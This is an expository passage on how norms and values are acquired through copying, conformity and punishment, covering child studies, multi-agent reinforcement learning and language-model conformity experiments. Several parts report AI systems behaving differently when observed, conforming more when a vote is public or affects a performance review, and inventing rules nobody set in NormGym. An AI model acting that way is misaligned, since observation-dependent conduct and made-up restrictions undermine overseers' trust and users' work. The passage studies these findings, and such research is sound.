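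A child who says "daddy tiger" aloud but points to the mother has not acquired a value, and neither has the assistant that withholds contracts only when a colleague is copied in. A large gap between public and private behaviour is good evidence that the learner has not acquired the value, but the absence of a gap proves little. The children in Horner and Whiten's experiment kept poking the stick into the top hole when they were alone, perhaps because they thought it helped.

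### How a majority grows

The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson worked out in the 1980s what conformity does to a population over time. Their rule is

p′ = p + D·p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

Here *p* is the share of people who have some habit, *p′* is the share among the next round of learners, and *D*, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly learners favour the majority. The term *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when the group is evenly split and zero when everyone or no one has the habit. The term 2*p* − 1 is positive when more than half the group has the habit and negative when fewer than half do, so it sets the direction of change.

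The rule follows from a model in which each newcomer looks at three people chosen at random. If all three agree, the newcomer does what they do. If two of the three withhold contracts, a newcomer who copied one of them at random would withhold with probability 2/3. A conformist would withhold with probability 2/3 + *D*/3, which is 5/6 when *D* = 0.5. If only one withholds, the probability is 1/3 for the random copier and 1/6 for a conformist with the same *D*. Averaging over all the trios a newcomer might meet gives the formula.

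If 60% of an office withholds contracts and *D* = 0.5, the change in one round is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.024, so the share rises to 62.4%. Growth speeds up at first, and after eight rounds about 91% withhold. If only 40% withhold at the start, the share falls to 37.6% after one round and about 9% after eight, so nearly everyone leaks. The formula doesn't depend on what the habit is or whom it hurts, so conformity amplifies any majority, good or bad. When habits are arbitrary, small early accidents could push similar groups in opposite directions.

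Following the majority can be sensible. If colleagues each learned from their own experience that leaking causes trouble, their agreement is stronger evidence than any one person's opinion. It is much weaker evidence if most of them copied each other. Conformity also hinders improvements, since a better way of doing things is rare when somebody first thinks of it.

Many experiments described as studies of conformity cannot measure *D*, because measuring it requires a group whose members disagree. In the picture-book study, the three peers were unanimous, so a child who copied one of them at random would have given the same answer as a child who followed the majority.

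### Artificial learners that follow an expert

Reinforcement learners don't automatically learn from each other. In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Ndousse and colleagues placed learners in a simple grid world where they earned points for visiting several goals in the right order and lost points for mistakes. The learners could see an expert that knew the order, but ordinary learners mostly failed to make use of it. They began to do so after the researchers adjusted the training environment and added a second task, predicting what they would see next, which encouraged them to represent what the expert was doing. These agents could then follow an expert in new environments, and those that also trained alone kept some of the skills when no expert was present.

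Bhoopchand and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, trained an agent to follow an expert's route through three-dimensional worlds. The agent had a memory and a training task that directed its attention to the expert. The expert sometimes disappeared during training, so the agent had to remember the route. After training, the agent could follow a human player through an unfamiliar world and repeat the route once the human had gone.

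The agents kept following the route after the human left, but the route still earned points, so this doesn't show that they had come to value it for its own sake. They copied because copying earned them reward, and the designers had chosen what to reward. Both experiments are good evidence that artificial agents can acquire skills socially, but they don't show whether an agent can acquire an aim this way.

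### Language models among other models

Language models can be swayed by a group without special training. Many experiments on them imitate those of the psychologist Solomon Asch in the 1950s, in which actors unanimously named the wrong line in a length comparison and people went along with them about 32% of the time. In one test in Weng, Chen and Wang's *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), Llama3-70B conformed 69.9% of the time when six other agents agreed and 32.6% when three did. The sharpest change came between five agreeing agents and six, when no dissenter remained.

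Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, found much lower rates of conformity. They repeated questions that a model had answered correctly by itself, after showing it the same wrong answer from seven scripted peers. Twelve open-weight models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time on average, and 6.7% when told to reason first. The models conformed most on the tasks that were hardest for them.

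A single ally who gave the right answer cut conformity among Asch's subjects to about 5.5%, but left the models' average roughly unchanged at 14.1%. Large models resisted a little more with each added ally. Models of 14 billion parameters or fewer mostly stuck with the wrong answer until its supporters were close to losing their majority, which suggests they responded more to the number of peers on each side than to the support of an ally.

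Soffer and colleagues also told models that they belonged to "Group Blue". A wrong majority from Group Blue then swayed them 16.4% of the time, compared with 4.2% for one from Group Green, although the labels meant nothing. These models are small by current standards, but *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) shows that frontier models conform too. It compares their answers to a single question, asked many times with and without an invented consensus.

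It is less certain how much of this conformity is social. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tests this by removing the peers. A model answered a question, then saw six unattributed lines asserting the same wrong answer, and answered again. It abandoned 66.5% of its correct answers, compared with 10.3% when it was merely asked to double-check. Attributing the lines to a panel of experts raised the figure to 79.4%, but attributing them to numbered people lowered it to 57.4%. Most of the effect therefore came from the repeated text. The six models tested were small, and other experiments used different procedures, so these rates can't simply be subtracted from the rates found elsewhere. Still, without such a control, researchers may mistake the effect of repetition for peer pressure.

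A model may also recognise the experiment. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), models almost never yielded to a wrong majority when the prompt didn't name the Asch experiment. Naming it made no difference to two Llama models, but led a third model, gpt-oss-120B, to reproduce Asch's result. One of the Llama models, Llama 3.1 8B, was also tested in Soffer and colleagues' study, where it gave in on more than 32% of the line comparisons. The same model can thus appear to conform almost never or more often than people do, depending on how the experimenters pose the problem.

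*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) used a secret ballot, the closest equivalent to the lamp in the picture-book study. It gave six models a private preference for an apple or a banana as a room decoration, told them that others preferred the opposite, and asked them to vote. There was no right answer. Four of the six conformed more when the prompt described the vote as public rather than secret. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to this but conformed much more when told the vote would count towards its performance review. Repeated text alone can't explain these differences, since the peers' statements were identical in both conditions. The models' conformity depended partly on an audience, even an imaginary one, and to that extent it fails the test for a value, as the children's spoken answers did.

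Uncertainty also seems to matter. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes cases in which a model's own evidence exactly balanced what others had chosen. In these cases, the models leaned towards their own evidence in a medical task and towards the group in a more uncertain legal task.

### A majority that holds its members

In all these experiments the peers followed a script. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, let the models influence each other. They gave 50 copies of one model one or other of two opposing opinions. At each step they picked a copy at random, told it what all the others currently supported, and asked which side it took. They found that across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the chance of choosing the first opinion nearly always followed

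P = ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

where *m* runs from −1, when everyone supports the second opinion, to +1, when everyone supports the first. The quantity β is the pull of the majority, and *h* is the model's own leaning. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1. In contrast to Boyd and Richerson's rule, this one lets the agents have a preference of their own, so it can show when the group overrides it.

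With β = 2 and a mild leaning of *h* = 0.1 towards the first opinion, an agent in an evenly split group (*m* = 0) picks the first opinion about 60% of the time, so support for it grows. But if only 20% of the group supports it at the start, *m* is −0.6 and an agent picks it about 12% of the time. Support then shrinks further, and the group settles on the second opinion, although it would have settled on the first from an even split.

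De Marzo and colleagues found that a group of Gemma 3 27B agents can get stuck on a position the model doesn't lean toward. On a pair of positions about gender, an evenly split group always moved to the same position, but when 90% of the agents started on the other, almost every run stayed there. On renewable energy against fossil fuels, the group returned to renewables from any starting point, presumably because the model's leaning was too strong. Groups could get stuck in this way on more than 60% of Gemma's opinion pairs. Temporary agitators can also cause a lasting shift. On the gender question, 35 agents that never changed their answer shifted the group of 50, and it did not shift back after they left.

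Nothing inside the agents in such a group had changed, although a visitor might conclude that they had adopted a new value. The agents had no memory from one step to the next, and the opinion persisted only because each agent saw the others holding it whenever its turn came. Moving one agent to an evenly divided group would bring back its old leaning.

### What copying leaves out

An agent can copy someone's behaviour perfectly without learning the reasons for it. Suppose the assistant sees a colleague decline, in two polite sentences, to send a supplier a draft contract on a Friday afternoon. It could learn not to send contracts, not to send drafts, not to send anything to that supplier, or not to send attachments on Fridays. Copying every detail is safe when the reason is unknown, which may be why children do it, but it doesn't tell the assistant what to do when the supplier asks for the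 salary list on a Monday. Watching more colleagues helps rule out incidental details, such as the day of the week, but it can't distinguish between two explanations that both fit everything the colleagues have done.

A learner can do better by inferring what would explain the behaviour. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built agents that assume others pursue their own interests while obeying some shared set of norms. When such an agent sees another agent pass up an easy gain, it becomes more confident that a norm forbids taking it.

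In the office example, suppose the assistant initially thinks there is a 10% chance of a rule against sending contracts out. When a supplier asks for a contract, it expects a colleague to send one 80% of the time if there is no rule and 5% of the time if there is. A refusal is then 0.95/0.20 = 4.75 times as likely if the rule exists. One refusal raises the assistant's estimate from 10% to about 35%, and three independent refusals raise it to about 92%. Current language models find this kind of inference hard. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that they sometimes learn from sanctions on their own actions but struggle to learn from what others do.

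This kind of inference can recover a rule but not necessarily its purpose, and it is limited to rules the agent can already express. It also doesn't give the agent a motive to follow the rule. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents comply because their designers built in a penalty for breaking any norm the agent believes in.

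## Punishment and approval as sources of norms

An assistant that learns by copying a colleague has to guess which parts of the colleague's behaviour matter. A rebuke makes the guess much easier. If the assistant sends forty emails in a day and a colleague replies curtly to the one with a draft contract attached, the assistant knows to look for the mistake in that email.

The curt reply changes the assistant's incentives and is also evidence that the team has a rule. Teammates who see the reply get the same evidence without having leaked anything. These effects can occur separately. A programmer who quietly deducted points from the assistant's reward would change its incentives, but nobody else would learn anything. A colleague who says "we don't send those out" in a friendly voice barely penalizes the assistant but still makes the rule clear. When a firm dismisses someone for leaking, what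 that person learns no longer matters to the office, but the remaining employees learn that the firm punishes leaks.

Approval can do all of this too, but maintaining a norm this way takes more work. In an office where almost everyone withholds contracts, people would rarely need to rebuke a leak but would have to praise discretion constantly. This may be why research on sanctions deals mostly with punishment.

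### Rewards and punishments as messages

The simple learner described at the start of this subject, which revises an estimate after every reward, treats a rebuke purely as a number, but people seem to intend rebukes as messages. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) compare two hypotheses about how people teach. A teacher might use rewards and punishments to shape behaviour through the learner's reward system, or to signal what she wants, expecting the learner to work it out. Ho and colleagues conclude that people use them as signals.

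The two hypotheses predict different behaviour from trainers when a learner could collect the same reward repeatedly. Suppose a trainer wants a dog to walk ten steps from the gate to its kennel, and gives it a biscuit for each step in the right direction. A dog that cared only about biscuits would get the most by alternately stepping forward and back. A trainer who thought of biscuits as reinforcement would prevent this by penalising each step back as much as a step forward is rewarded, while one who used biscuits to signal approval wouldn't see a need for the penalty.

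An earlier paper, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, used a virtual animal-training task to tell the two kinds of teacher apart. People gave feedback on isolated actions in one experiment and while the animal was learning in another. In both, the feedback fitted the communication model better than the reward-maximising one. In the experiments in *Punishment: Incentive or Communication?*, people expected a punishment that carried a message but imposed no loss on its target to work as well as one that imposed a loss, and in some situations they preferred it.

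An assistant that treats reactions as scores may learn the wrong norm. Suppose a colleague thanks it for checking before it forwards a document, meaning that it should check when a document looks sensitive. If the assistant only counts thanks, it may start asking permission to forward the lunch menu. An assistant that took her thanks as a message would avoid this mistake, but it would still need a motive to do what she wants.

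Messages also change as people pass them on. In *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, participants taught one another in chains. The first participants learned only that an action, such as eating poisonous berries, was inadvisable, not whether anyone forbade it. By the fourth generation, learners reliably inferred that the action was impermissible and that people would punish it. Teachers had increasingly left out the description and passed on bare commands such as "Don't eat the purple berries!", which learners tended to hear as rules. This happened in all five scenarios tested. A group can therefore acquire a norm that nobody intended to create, and its current members may not know the reason for it.

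### Children as enforcers

Someone who has learned a rule may go on to enforce it, and children do so from an early age. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, taught invented games to 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds. In a game called "daxing", the player pushed a block across a board and into a gutter with a wooden bat. The experimenter also tilted the board so that the block slid in by itself, and treated this as an accident. A puppet called Max then said he was going to dax, and tilted the board. In the control version, the experimenter presented both actions as equally good and named neither, and Max said only that he was going to show the child something.

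The three-year-olds objected much more often when tilting the board was a mistake, and many of their objections were about how the game ought to go, such as "No! It does not go like this!" The two-year-olds rarely made objections of this kind. But when Rakoczy and colleagues also counted simple commands such as "Take the stick!", they found that children of both ages protested more when Max had made a mistake.

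A second study made the comparison stricter. All the children learned the same kind of game, and Max always did something ordinary with the pieces, such as building with the blocks. Only his announcement varied. The three-year-olds protested when he had said he would dax too, but mostly let him build when he had said he would rather do that. Another group of two-year-olds showed a weaker version of this pattern with simpler games. The children evidently protested because Max was breaking the rules of a game he had joined, rather than because they objected to building.

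Heyes has a simpler explanation for early enforcement. People and other animals tend to like what is familiar, and unexpected events are usually unpleasant, so a child who sees someone behave oddly feels bad and becomes less friendly. This could account for some of the protests even in the second study, because a puppet that announces one thing and does another is surprising. It doesn't explain as well why three-year-olds told Max how the game went instead of just being cross with him. The difference matters to designers because agents that punished whatever surprised them would enforce the group's norms but would also punish a colleague who had found a better way of doing things.

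Rakoczy and colleagues also found that the children who protested most were those who had been most ready to help in a warm-up, in which Max made practical mistakes such as forgetting a tool. Some of the quiet children may have noticed the mistake in the game but been too shy to mention it. An assistant that takes silence for approval could likewise miss objections that people are too shy to raise.

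Children were willing to enforce the rules of daxing even though the rules were a few minutes old and affected no one's welfare. If people will defend rules like that, is there any limit to the norms that punishment can support?

### Why punishment can stabilise almost anything

Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, argued that punishment can stabilise any behaviour, not only cooperation. They modelled a group in which behaviours that bring higher payoffs become more common. A behaviour is stable if, once everybody has adopted it, anyone who deviates does worse. The following simplified version uses invented numbers.

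In an office of *n* people, someone who withholds a contract gives up *c* points of goodwill from the supplier. Each rebuke costs the person who receives it *p* points and the person who gives it *k* points. If everyone else rebukes leaks, a lone leaker gains *c* and loses (*n* − 1)*p*, so leaking doesn't pay as long as

(*n* − 1)*p* > *c*

With ten people, *c* = 1 and *p* = 0.5, the leaker gains 1 point and loses 4.5. Three colleagues willing to rebuke her would be enough, since three rebukes would take 1.5 points from her.

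But rebuking people is a nuisance. If *k* = 0.2, a colleague who withholds contracts herself but never rebukes anyone saves 0.2 points every time somebody slips, and she benefits from the office's discretion as much as everyone else. Her habit should spread until fewer than three people still rebuke leaks, at which point leaking becomes worthwhile again. Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe punishers as providing a public good that cooperators who don't punish can exploit. They also cite the 1992 paper for the related point that where punishing brings private benefits, it may spread at first but can't become more than modestly common.

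Boyd and Richerson solve this problem with a strategy they call moralistic. Its followers comply, punish those who don't, and punish those who fail to punish. The colleague who never rebukes anyone still saves 0.2 points when somebody slips, but she now loses 4 because the eight others rebuke her for it. The office doesn't need an endless series of further rules about who punishes whom, because failing to punish is an offence at every level. Hardly anyone leaks or stays silent, so being this strict loses them very few points in practice.

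Rules about how to enforce norms are called metanorms. According to *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, metanorms vary a great deal between societies, which suggests that people learn them socially, as they do other norms.

This argument holds whether or not the behaviour benefits the group. Suppose the same office has a custom of staying until nine every evening. Each person who stays loses 1 point and, because tired people make mistakes that everyone has to fix, also takes 0.3 points from each of the office's ten members, including herself. Someone who goes home early on her own saves 1.3 points but loses 4.5 in rebukes, so she stays. When everyone stays, each member loses 4 points an evening, and all of them would be better off without the custom.

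Enforcement can therefore make a norm last without making it a good one, and how vigorously a group defends a norm is little evidence of its merits. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that a community of artificial agents will teach its newcomers good values. However, the result helps explain which norms can last once a group has them, and is much less informative about which norms a group is likely to adopt. In the office example, the custom of staying late puts no pressure on anyone until at least three people will rebuke those who leave.

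### How a pointless taboo can help

Boyd and Richerson's examples of norms that people might enforce include wearing a tie, being kind to animals and eating the brains of dead relatives. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) quote this list in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, which examines silly rules, meaning enforced norms whose content makes no direct difference to anyone's welfare. Every society has many silly rules, although obeying and enforcing them takes effort that people could spend on something useful. One explanation is that following them is an easy way to show group membership. Another is that people can't tell which of their inherited rules matter, so they keep them all. Köster and colleagues propose that silly rules also give a group practice in enforcement.

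They tested the idea with multi-agent reinforcement learning. Eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of 12, moved around a two-dimensional world eating berries of various colours. Each berry was worth 4 points, but one colour was poisonous, and 100 time steps after eating it an agent began to earn only 1 point per berry. By then the agent had usually eaten many other berries, so it was very hard to learn which one had poisoned it, a difficulty known as a credit assignment problem.

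Every agent could also fire a beam at another. This cost the agent that fired 20 points and its target 35. What varied was whether firing could ever pay:

| Condition | Berries that mark the eater | Effect of hitting a marked agent |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | None | Not applicable |
| Important rule | The poisonous berry | The agent that fires gains 15 points |
| Silly rule | The poisonous berry and one harmless berry | The agent that fires gains 15 points |

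When an agent was marked, the other agents saw it change colour, but it couldn't see its own mark. The agents began with no concept of a rule or a punishment, and had to learn even how to navigate from raw pixels.

The point values explain why agents had to learn enforcement before compliance. A forbidden berry brings 4 points and a successful punishment takes away 35, so eating the berry loses points on average once the chance of punishment exceeds 4/35, or about 11%. While the other agents still miss too often to reach that rate, the taboo has no effect. An agent that fires gains 15 points for hitting a marked target and loses 20 for hitting an unmarked one, so it gains points on average only if more than 57% of its hits are on marked targets.

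*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, contains most of the detailed results. The populations never learned to avoid the poisonous berry without any taboo, but they did when eating it was taboo. As expected, successful punishments first became more common as agents improved at enforcement, then became rarer as other agents stopped eating forbidden berries.

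Adding the pointless taboo made agents eat more forbidden berries early in training, as expected with twice as many kinds forbidden. But it also meant that more agents were marked, which gave the others more chances to practise punishing. Later, populations with two taboos ate fewer forbidden berries in total than populations with one, and they avoided the poisonous kind better throughout training. Agents have to learn to avoid each kind of berry separately, but punishing a marked agent takes much the same skill whichever kind it ate, so practice in enforcing the pointless taboo carried over to the important one.

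The extra taboo's effect on the group's total reward is less clear. Each correct punishment reduced that total by 20 points, and each mistaken one reduced it by 55. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten stages and compared the total rewards of populations with one taboo and with two. The populations with two taboos did better in the middle of training, and the difference was clearly significant in the third and fourth stages (p = 0.0005 and p = 0.003), but the advantage had disappeared by the end. The extra taboo did have one lasting benefit, which Köster and colleagues can't explain. Some populations with one taboo learned to punish accurately and then went back to firing at innocent agents, but those with two taboos did not.

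The silly rule tended to help more when there were more agents, more kinds of berry or a slower-acting poison, though the benefit didn't increase steadily. This makes sense if learning it takes extra training that is worthwhile only when the useful lesson is hard to learn.

The experiment shows how a group can learn to enforce and obey rules, but not where the rules come from. The experimenters decided which berries were taboo, marked the offenders, and rewarded agents for punishing them. Because of that reward, agents had no reason to leave punishment to others, so the problem that Boyd and Richerson's moralistic strategy solves never arose. Whether any of these agents would have kept avoiding the harmless berry after the others stopped punishing them is a separate question.

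### Agents that learn what their group punishes

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, left the content of the norms to the agents. Each of their agents has two parts. One is a classifier, a neural network that looks at a scene and predicts whether the group would punish what another agent has been doing. It learns from a public record of every occasion on which one agent was in range to zap another and either did so or held back. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this record to gossip, or to a database in which self-driving cars note every time one driver honks at another. The agent's other part chooses its actions, and earns an extra reward for punishing in line with the group:

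- a bonus if it punishes when the classifier puts the chance of disapproval at 50% or more
- a penalty if it punishes when the classifier puts the chance below 50%
- nothing if it doesn't punish

This extra reward is an innate drive, but it doesn't specify which behaviour to punish. It also differs from the moralistic strategy because an agent that never punishes misses out on bonuses, but nobody punishes it.

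In one of the two test games, sixteen agents tended a field of red, green and blue berries. Each colour grew faster the larger its share of the field, so everyone would have gained by agreeing on one colour. But half of the agents got double the reward from red berries and the other half from green, and all of them preferred eating berries to planting them. In the other game, the agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up.

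Groups with the classifier coordinated better than ordinary reinforcement learners in both games and earned more, even after subtracting what they lost to punishment. The number of zaps stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the cleaning game, so the improvement must have come from better-aimed punishment. In the berry game, agents became more likely to zap those that planted the wrong colour or didn't plant at all.

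The colour a group settled on depended partly on chance. If agents happened to punish some behaviour a little more than others early in training, their classifiers learned the pattern and their bonuses led them to punish that behaviour more, which strengthened the pattern. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect. Some groups ended up with fields of blue berries, although none of their members preferred blue to red or green. This demonstrates Boyd and Richerson's point on a small scale, except that the agents developed the bad norm by themselves.

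The design has weaknesses that would matter outside a game. Agents that learned only from the sanctions they saw themselves did better than ordinary learners but worse than agents with the full public record. The researchers also had to stop the classifier from learning after a while, because when they let it continue, the group's earnings rose sharply and then fell. They aren't sure why, but once nobody plants blue berries, nobody gets punished for it, and the classifier may gradually lose what it learned about the group's disapproval. The agents' colours also showed what work they had last done, which made offenders easy to identify, whereas an office assistant would have to judge colleagues on conduct that leaves no visible trace.

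### Inferring norms from conduct and sanctions together

A learner that depends on punishments needs many of them. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents, which infer norms from what others do, need far less experience. In the main test, a newcomer watched three experienced agents who harvested apples, cleaned a river and paid each other for work. The newcomer considered 68 possible norms, five of which were in force. It learned most of the five within 300 steps, whereas learners that rely on trial and error need millions.

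By the end, the newcomer had acquired 83% of the norms in force, but only 32% of the norms it firmly believed in were real. With five real norms, that comes to roughly four correct beliefs and nine mistaken ones. For example, it concluded that nobody was allowed to move when more than 55% of the river was dirty, a situation that never came up because the others kept the river clean. Some other mistaken norms overlapped with real ones. The newcomer also missed one real norm, which required farmers to pay the cleaners. Farmers often had trouble catching up with the cleaners, and after 300 steps the newcomer was only 40% confident that the duty existed.

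Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan left sanctions out of these experiments, but they point out that a sanction would be both evidence that a norm exists and a motive to comply with it. In the office example, the assistant began with a 10% belief in a rule against sending contracts out, and one colleague's refusal to send one raised that to 35%. Suppose the assistant had instead seen a colleague send a contract and receive a rebuke. If colleagues rebuke a leak 60% of the time when there is a rule and only 2% of the time when there isn't, the rebuke is 30 times as likely under the rule. The assistant's belief would rise from 10% to 77%, higher than two refusals would raise it. A leak that drew no rebuke would lower a belief of 50% to 29%.

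Seeing whether agents were sanctioned would also have helped the newcomer in the dirty river case. If one agent had moved while the river was filthy and nobody had minded, the newcomer could have dropped the imaginary rule. An observer can see what people avoid from their conduct alone, but reactions help show whether they avoid it because of a norm.

In another experiment, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan started with three novices and no established norms. Each novice tentatively followed norms that it thought might exist, the others took this as evidence for those norms, and the group gradually came to agree on a shared set without any punishment. Many of these norms were pointless "silly rules". The agents had a built-in reluctance to break any norm they believed existed, so they had no reason to consider whether it was worth having.

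### Can current models pick up an unfamiliar norm?

Language models are trained on text that describes most human norms, so a model that behaves well in an office may be recalling that text. Li and colleagues built NormGym to test whether models can learn a norm they couldn't already know. It measures normative competence, the ability to infer a community's norms from behaviour and sanctions and to act on them.

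A model controls a newcomer in a small grid world, such as a café or a library, with several other agents going about their business. The newcomer has two things to do, for example to take a seat and then leave. The community has one hidden norm, which Li and colleagues chose from a set of 50 and made deliberately arbitrary. The norms fall into four families:

- **Access** norms concern where agents may go, for instance that nobody may leave by the left door.
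- **Procedure** norms concern how or when an agent may act, for instance that agents may move only on even-numbered turns.
- **Coordination** norms concern the shape of the queue at a counter, which may have to zigzag or bend to one side.
- **Allocation** norms concern who gets what, for instance that agents in orange shirts must sit in one corner and agents in green in another.

Any agent can break the norm, but a red cross visible to everyone then appears on it for one step. The newcomer gets 10 points for each goal and loses 20 for each violation, so one violation cancels the reward for reaching both goals. It has 200 steps to watch, act and write down what it thinks the norm is. At least one other agent doesn't know the norm, so that there are violations to observe. Li and colleagues then freeze the newcomer's written belief and test the newcomer in new situations, both in the same café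 and in a place it hasn't seen. In each test, the shortest route to the goals breaks the norm, and the newcomer passes only if it reaches both goals without a violation.

The table gives the percentage of tests passed in the familiar café. The "Sol, told" column shows GPT-5.6 Sol's results when it is told the norm at the start.

| Norm family | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Sol, told | Best human |
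|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 69.4 | 69.4 | 36.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Procedure | 48.5 | 45.5 | 0.0 | 84.8 | 100.0 |
| Coordination | 66.7 | 20.8 | 37.5 | 91.7 | 88.0 |
| Allocation | 30.3 | 48.5 | 15.2 | 84.8 | 67.0 |
| All | 55.3 | 44.0 | 24.0 | 90.7 | 88.0 |

Sol's score more than doubled, from 44.0% to 90.7%, when it didn't have to discover the norm, so its main difficulty was learning the norm rather than following it. The errands themselves were not too hard, since Opus 5 achieved 95.7% of its goals. What the models learned carried over fairly well to unfamiliar places, where Opus 5 passed 51.3% of tests and Sol 40.7%. Four smaller open models passed almost none in either setting.

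Li and colleagues had fifty people each attempt two of 25 norms, which makes about four attempts per norm. The human figure uses the best result for each norm rather than an average, because they wanted to check that the tasks were solvable. It therefore can't show how far the models are from an ordinary person.

#### What the models overlooked

The models learned mainly from their own mistakes. Their beliefs improved most after the newcomer broke the norm, less after it saw another agent do so, and hardly at all after it watched others comply. Human participants mostly said that they relied on watching others, or on both kinds of evidence equally. In one run, Sol concluded at step 40 that agents must keep a certain distance from members of other groups. Over the next 56 steps, other agents broke this imaginary rule 173 times and nobody marked them for it. Sol revised this belief only when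 it received a mark itself.

Because violations in NormGym always bring a mark, a single unmarked move should have been enough to refute Sol's belief. Limited memory only partly explains the error. The models could look back over only the last ten steps, but with about three counterexamples per step, about thirty would have been in view at any time. The way the information was presented may also have contributed. A newcomer's own marks were reported in the text of the prompt, while marks on others appeared in the picture of the scene, where they were easier to miss.

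The stronger models also invented rules, as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's newcomer did. When Li and colleagues split Opus 5's final beliefs into separate rules, 43% of the rules had no basis in the actual norm and another 29% just repeated the instructions. In one case, Opus 5 correctly described a queue that bent to the left, then added a rule about which way to leave and a list of areas to avoid. Such unnecessary caution may do no harm in a test of compliance, but it could create new silly rules in a group of agents that enforced what they believed.

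A model might pass without understanding the norm, just by copying the other agents. To check this, Li and colleagues took eight norms on which Sol had a perfect score and gave all the other agents an extra habit unrelated to the norm, such as always using the same door or pausing after every step. Sol never mistook the habit for the norm, and it kept its perfect score on six of the eight. It did worse on the other two, which both forbade a door. In one of these, it took the others' pauses as a sign of rules about queueing and giving way. So Sol wasn't merely imitating, at least on norms it had already shown it could learn.

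#### Punishment without inference

Li and colleagues also trained simple reinforcement learners separately on each norm for a million steps. These learners had no prior knowledge and made no explicit guesses about rules, so sanctions worked almost entirely as incentives. Without penalties for violations and collisions, the basic learner reached all of its goals in the familiar café, but it did so without breaking the norm in only 6.7% of tests. With penalties, that figure rose to 8.0%, and its success at reaching goals fell to 10.7%. It stood still more than half the time, and in about a fifth of the tests it never moved. An office assistant trained this way might stop answering email after a few rebukes about contracts.

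Training a language model for the task helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small, four-billion-parameter model on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Before training, it passed none of the tests. The most successful method trained it both to choose permitted actions and to judge whether other agents' moves broke the norm, which raised its score to 13.7%. A model trained only to judge other agents' moves improved from 53.4% accuracy, barely better than guessing, to 79.9% on norms it hadn't seen. But this skill didn't help it pass the full test, and none of the methods made the model revise its beliefs much in response to what other agents did. A larger model might benefit more.

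NormGym is simpler than any real community. The neighbours follow scripts, the norm never changes, and every violation brings an immediate sanction that everybody can see. In an office, a rebuke may come a week late, in private, from one colleague out of ten, and be partly about something else. These differences should make real norms harder to learn, though real colleagues, unlike the scripted neighbours, can answer questions. The newcomers in NormGym also never have to sanction anyone, so a model could get a perfect score and still never object when others break the norm.

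## How outside approval becomes a value the agent holds

An ordinary reinforcement learner gives up a behaviour once it learns that the reward for it has stopped. People, however, often continue a behaviour without the reward. For example, someone who left a firm ten years ago may still refuse to repeat what she read in its contracts, even to a stranger on a train who could never report her.

Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, tested this tendency with a simple task. Participants, alone and anonymous, moved a circle across a screen to a finishing line. They began with 20 units of money and lost one every second, so they earned the most by going straight there. A red light stood on the way, and the instructions said that the rule was to wait until it turned green. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it hurt no one. Even so, 70% of participants waited. In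 a version that first checked whether people understood what waiting would cost them, 58% did.

This doesn't mean that 58% of people value waiting at red lights. About 90% of a separate group of spectators thought most people would find jumping the light inappropriate, and the participants could presumably guess this. Gächter and colleagues attribute most of the waiting to such expectations and to unconditional respect for rules. *Perceived legitimacy of normative expectations motivates compliance with social norms* points out that fear of punishment and desire for esteem are instrumental motives, and discusses the possibility that people also want to meet others' expectations as an end in itself. A traveller who knows that an American waiter expects a 15% tip may leave one just to meet that expectation.

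### Where a norm could sit in a learner

Morris and Cushman (2018), in *A Common Framework for Theories of Norm Compliance*, restate rival explanations of why people comply with norms in terms of reinforcement learning. Researchers can then ask whether a norm changes the sanctions a learner expects, the habits it has formed or the rewards it feels. All three changes produce the same behaviour while the enforcers are around.

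Suppose, as before, that the office assistant gains 1 point by sending a supplier a contract and loses 3 if a colleague rebukes it. If it works out the consequences of each action, it sends the contract whenever the chance of a rebuke is below one in three. Telling it that the strict colleagues have left is enough to change what it does that afternoon. Kelly, in *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, calls a norm that someone follows in this way an incentivised norm. His example is a driver who loves speed but keeps to the limit of 55 miles per hour because she fears a ticket. She speeds up as soon as she reaches a stretch she knows the police don't patrol.

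Learning that circumstances have changed doesn't change a habit. The assistant's estimate for sharing, which four rebukes had lowered to −0.03, summarises its past, so hearing that the colleagues have left doesn't alter it. The estimate would rise only if the assistant sent a contract and escaped a rebuke, and until it rose above the 0 expected from declining, the assistant would look principled. One such leak would be enough here, since it would raise the estimate to about 0.07. If many more rebukes had lowered the estimate to −2, it would take eleven unpunished leaks.

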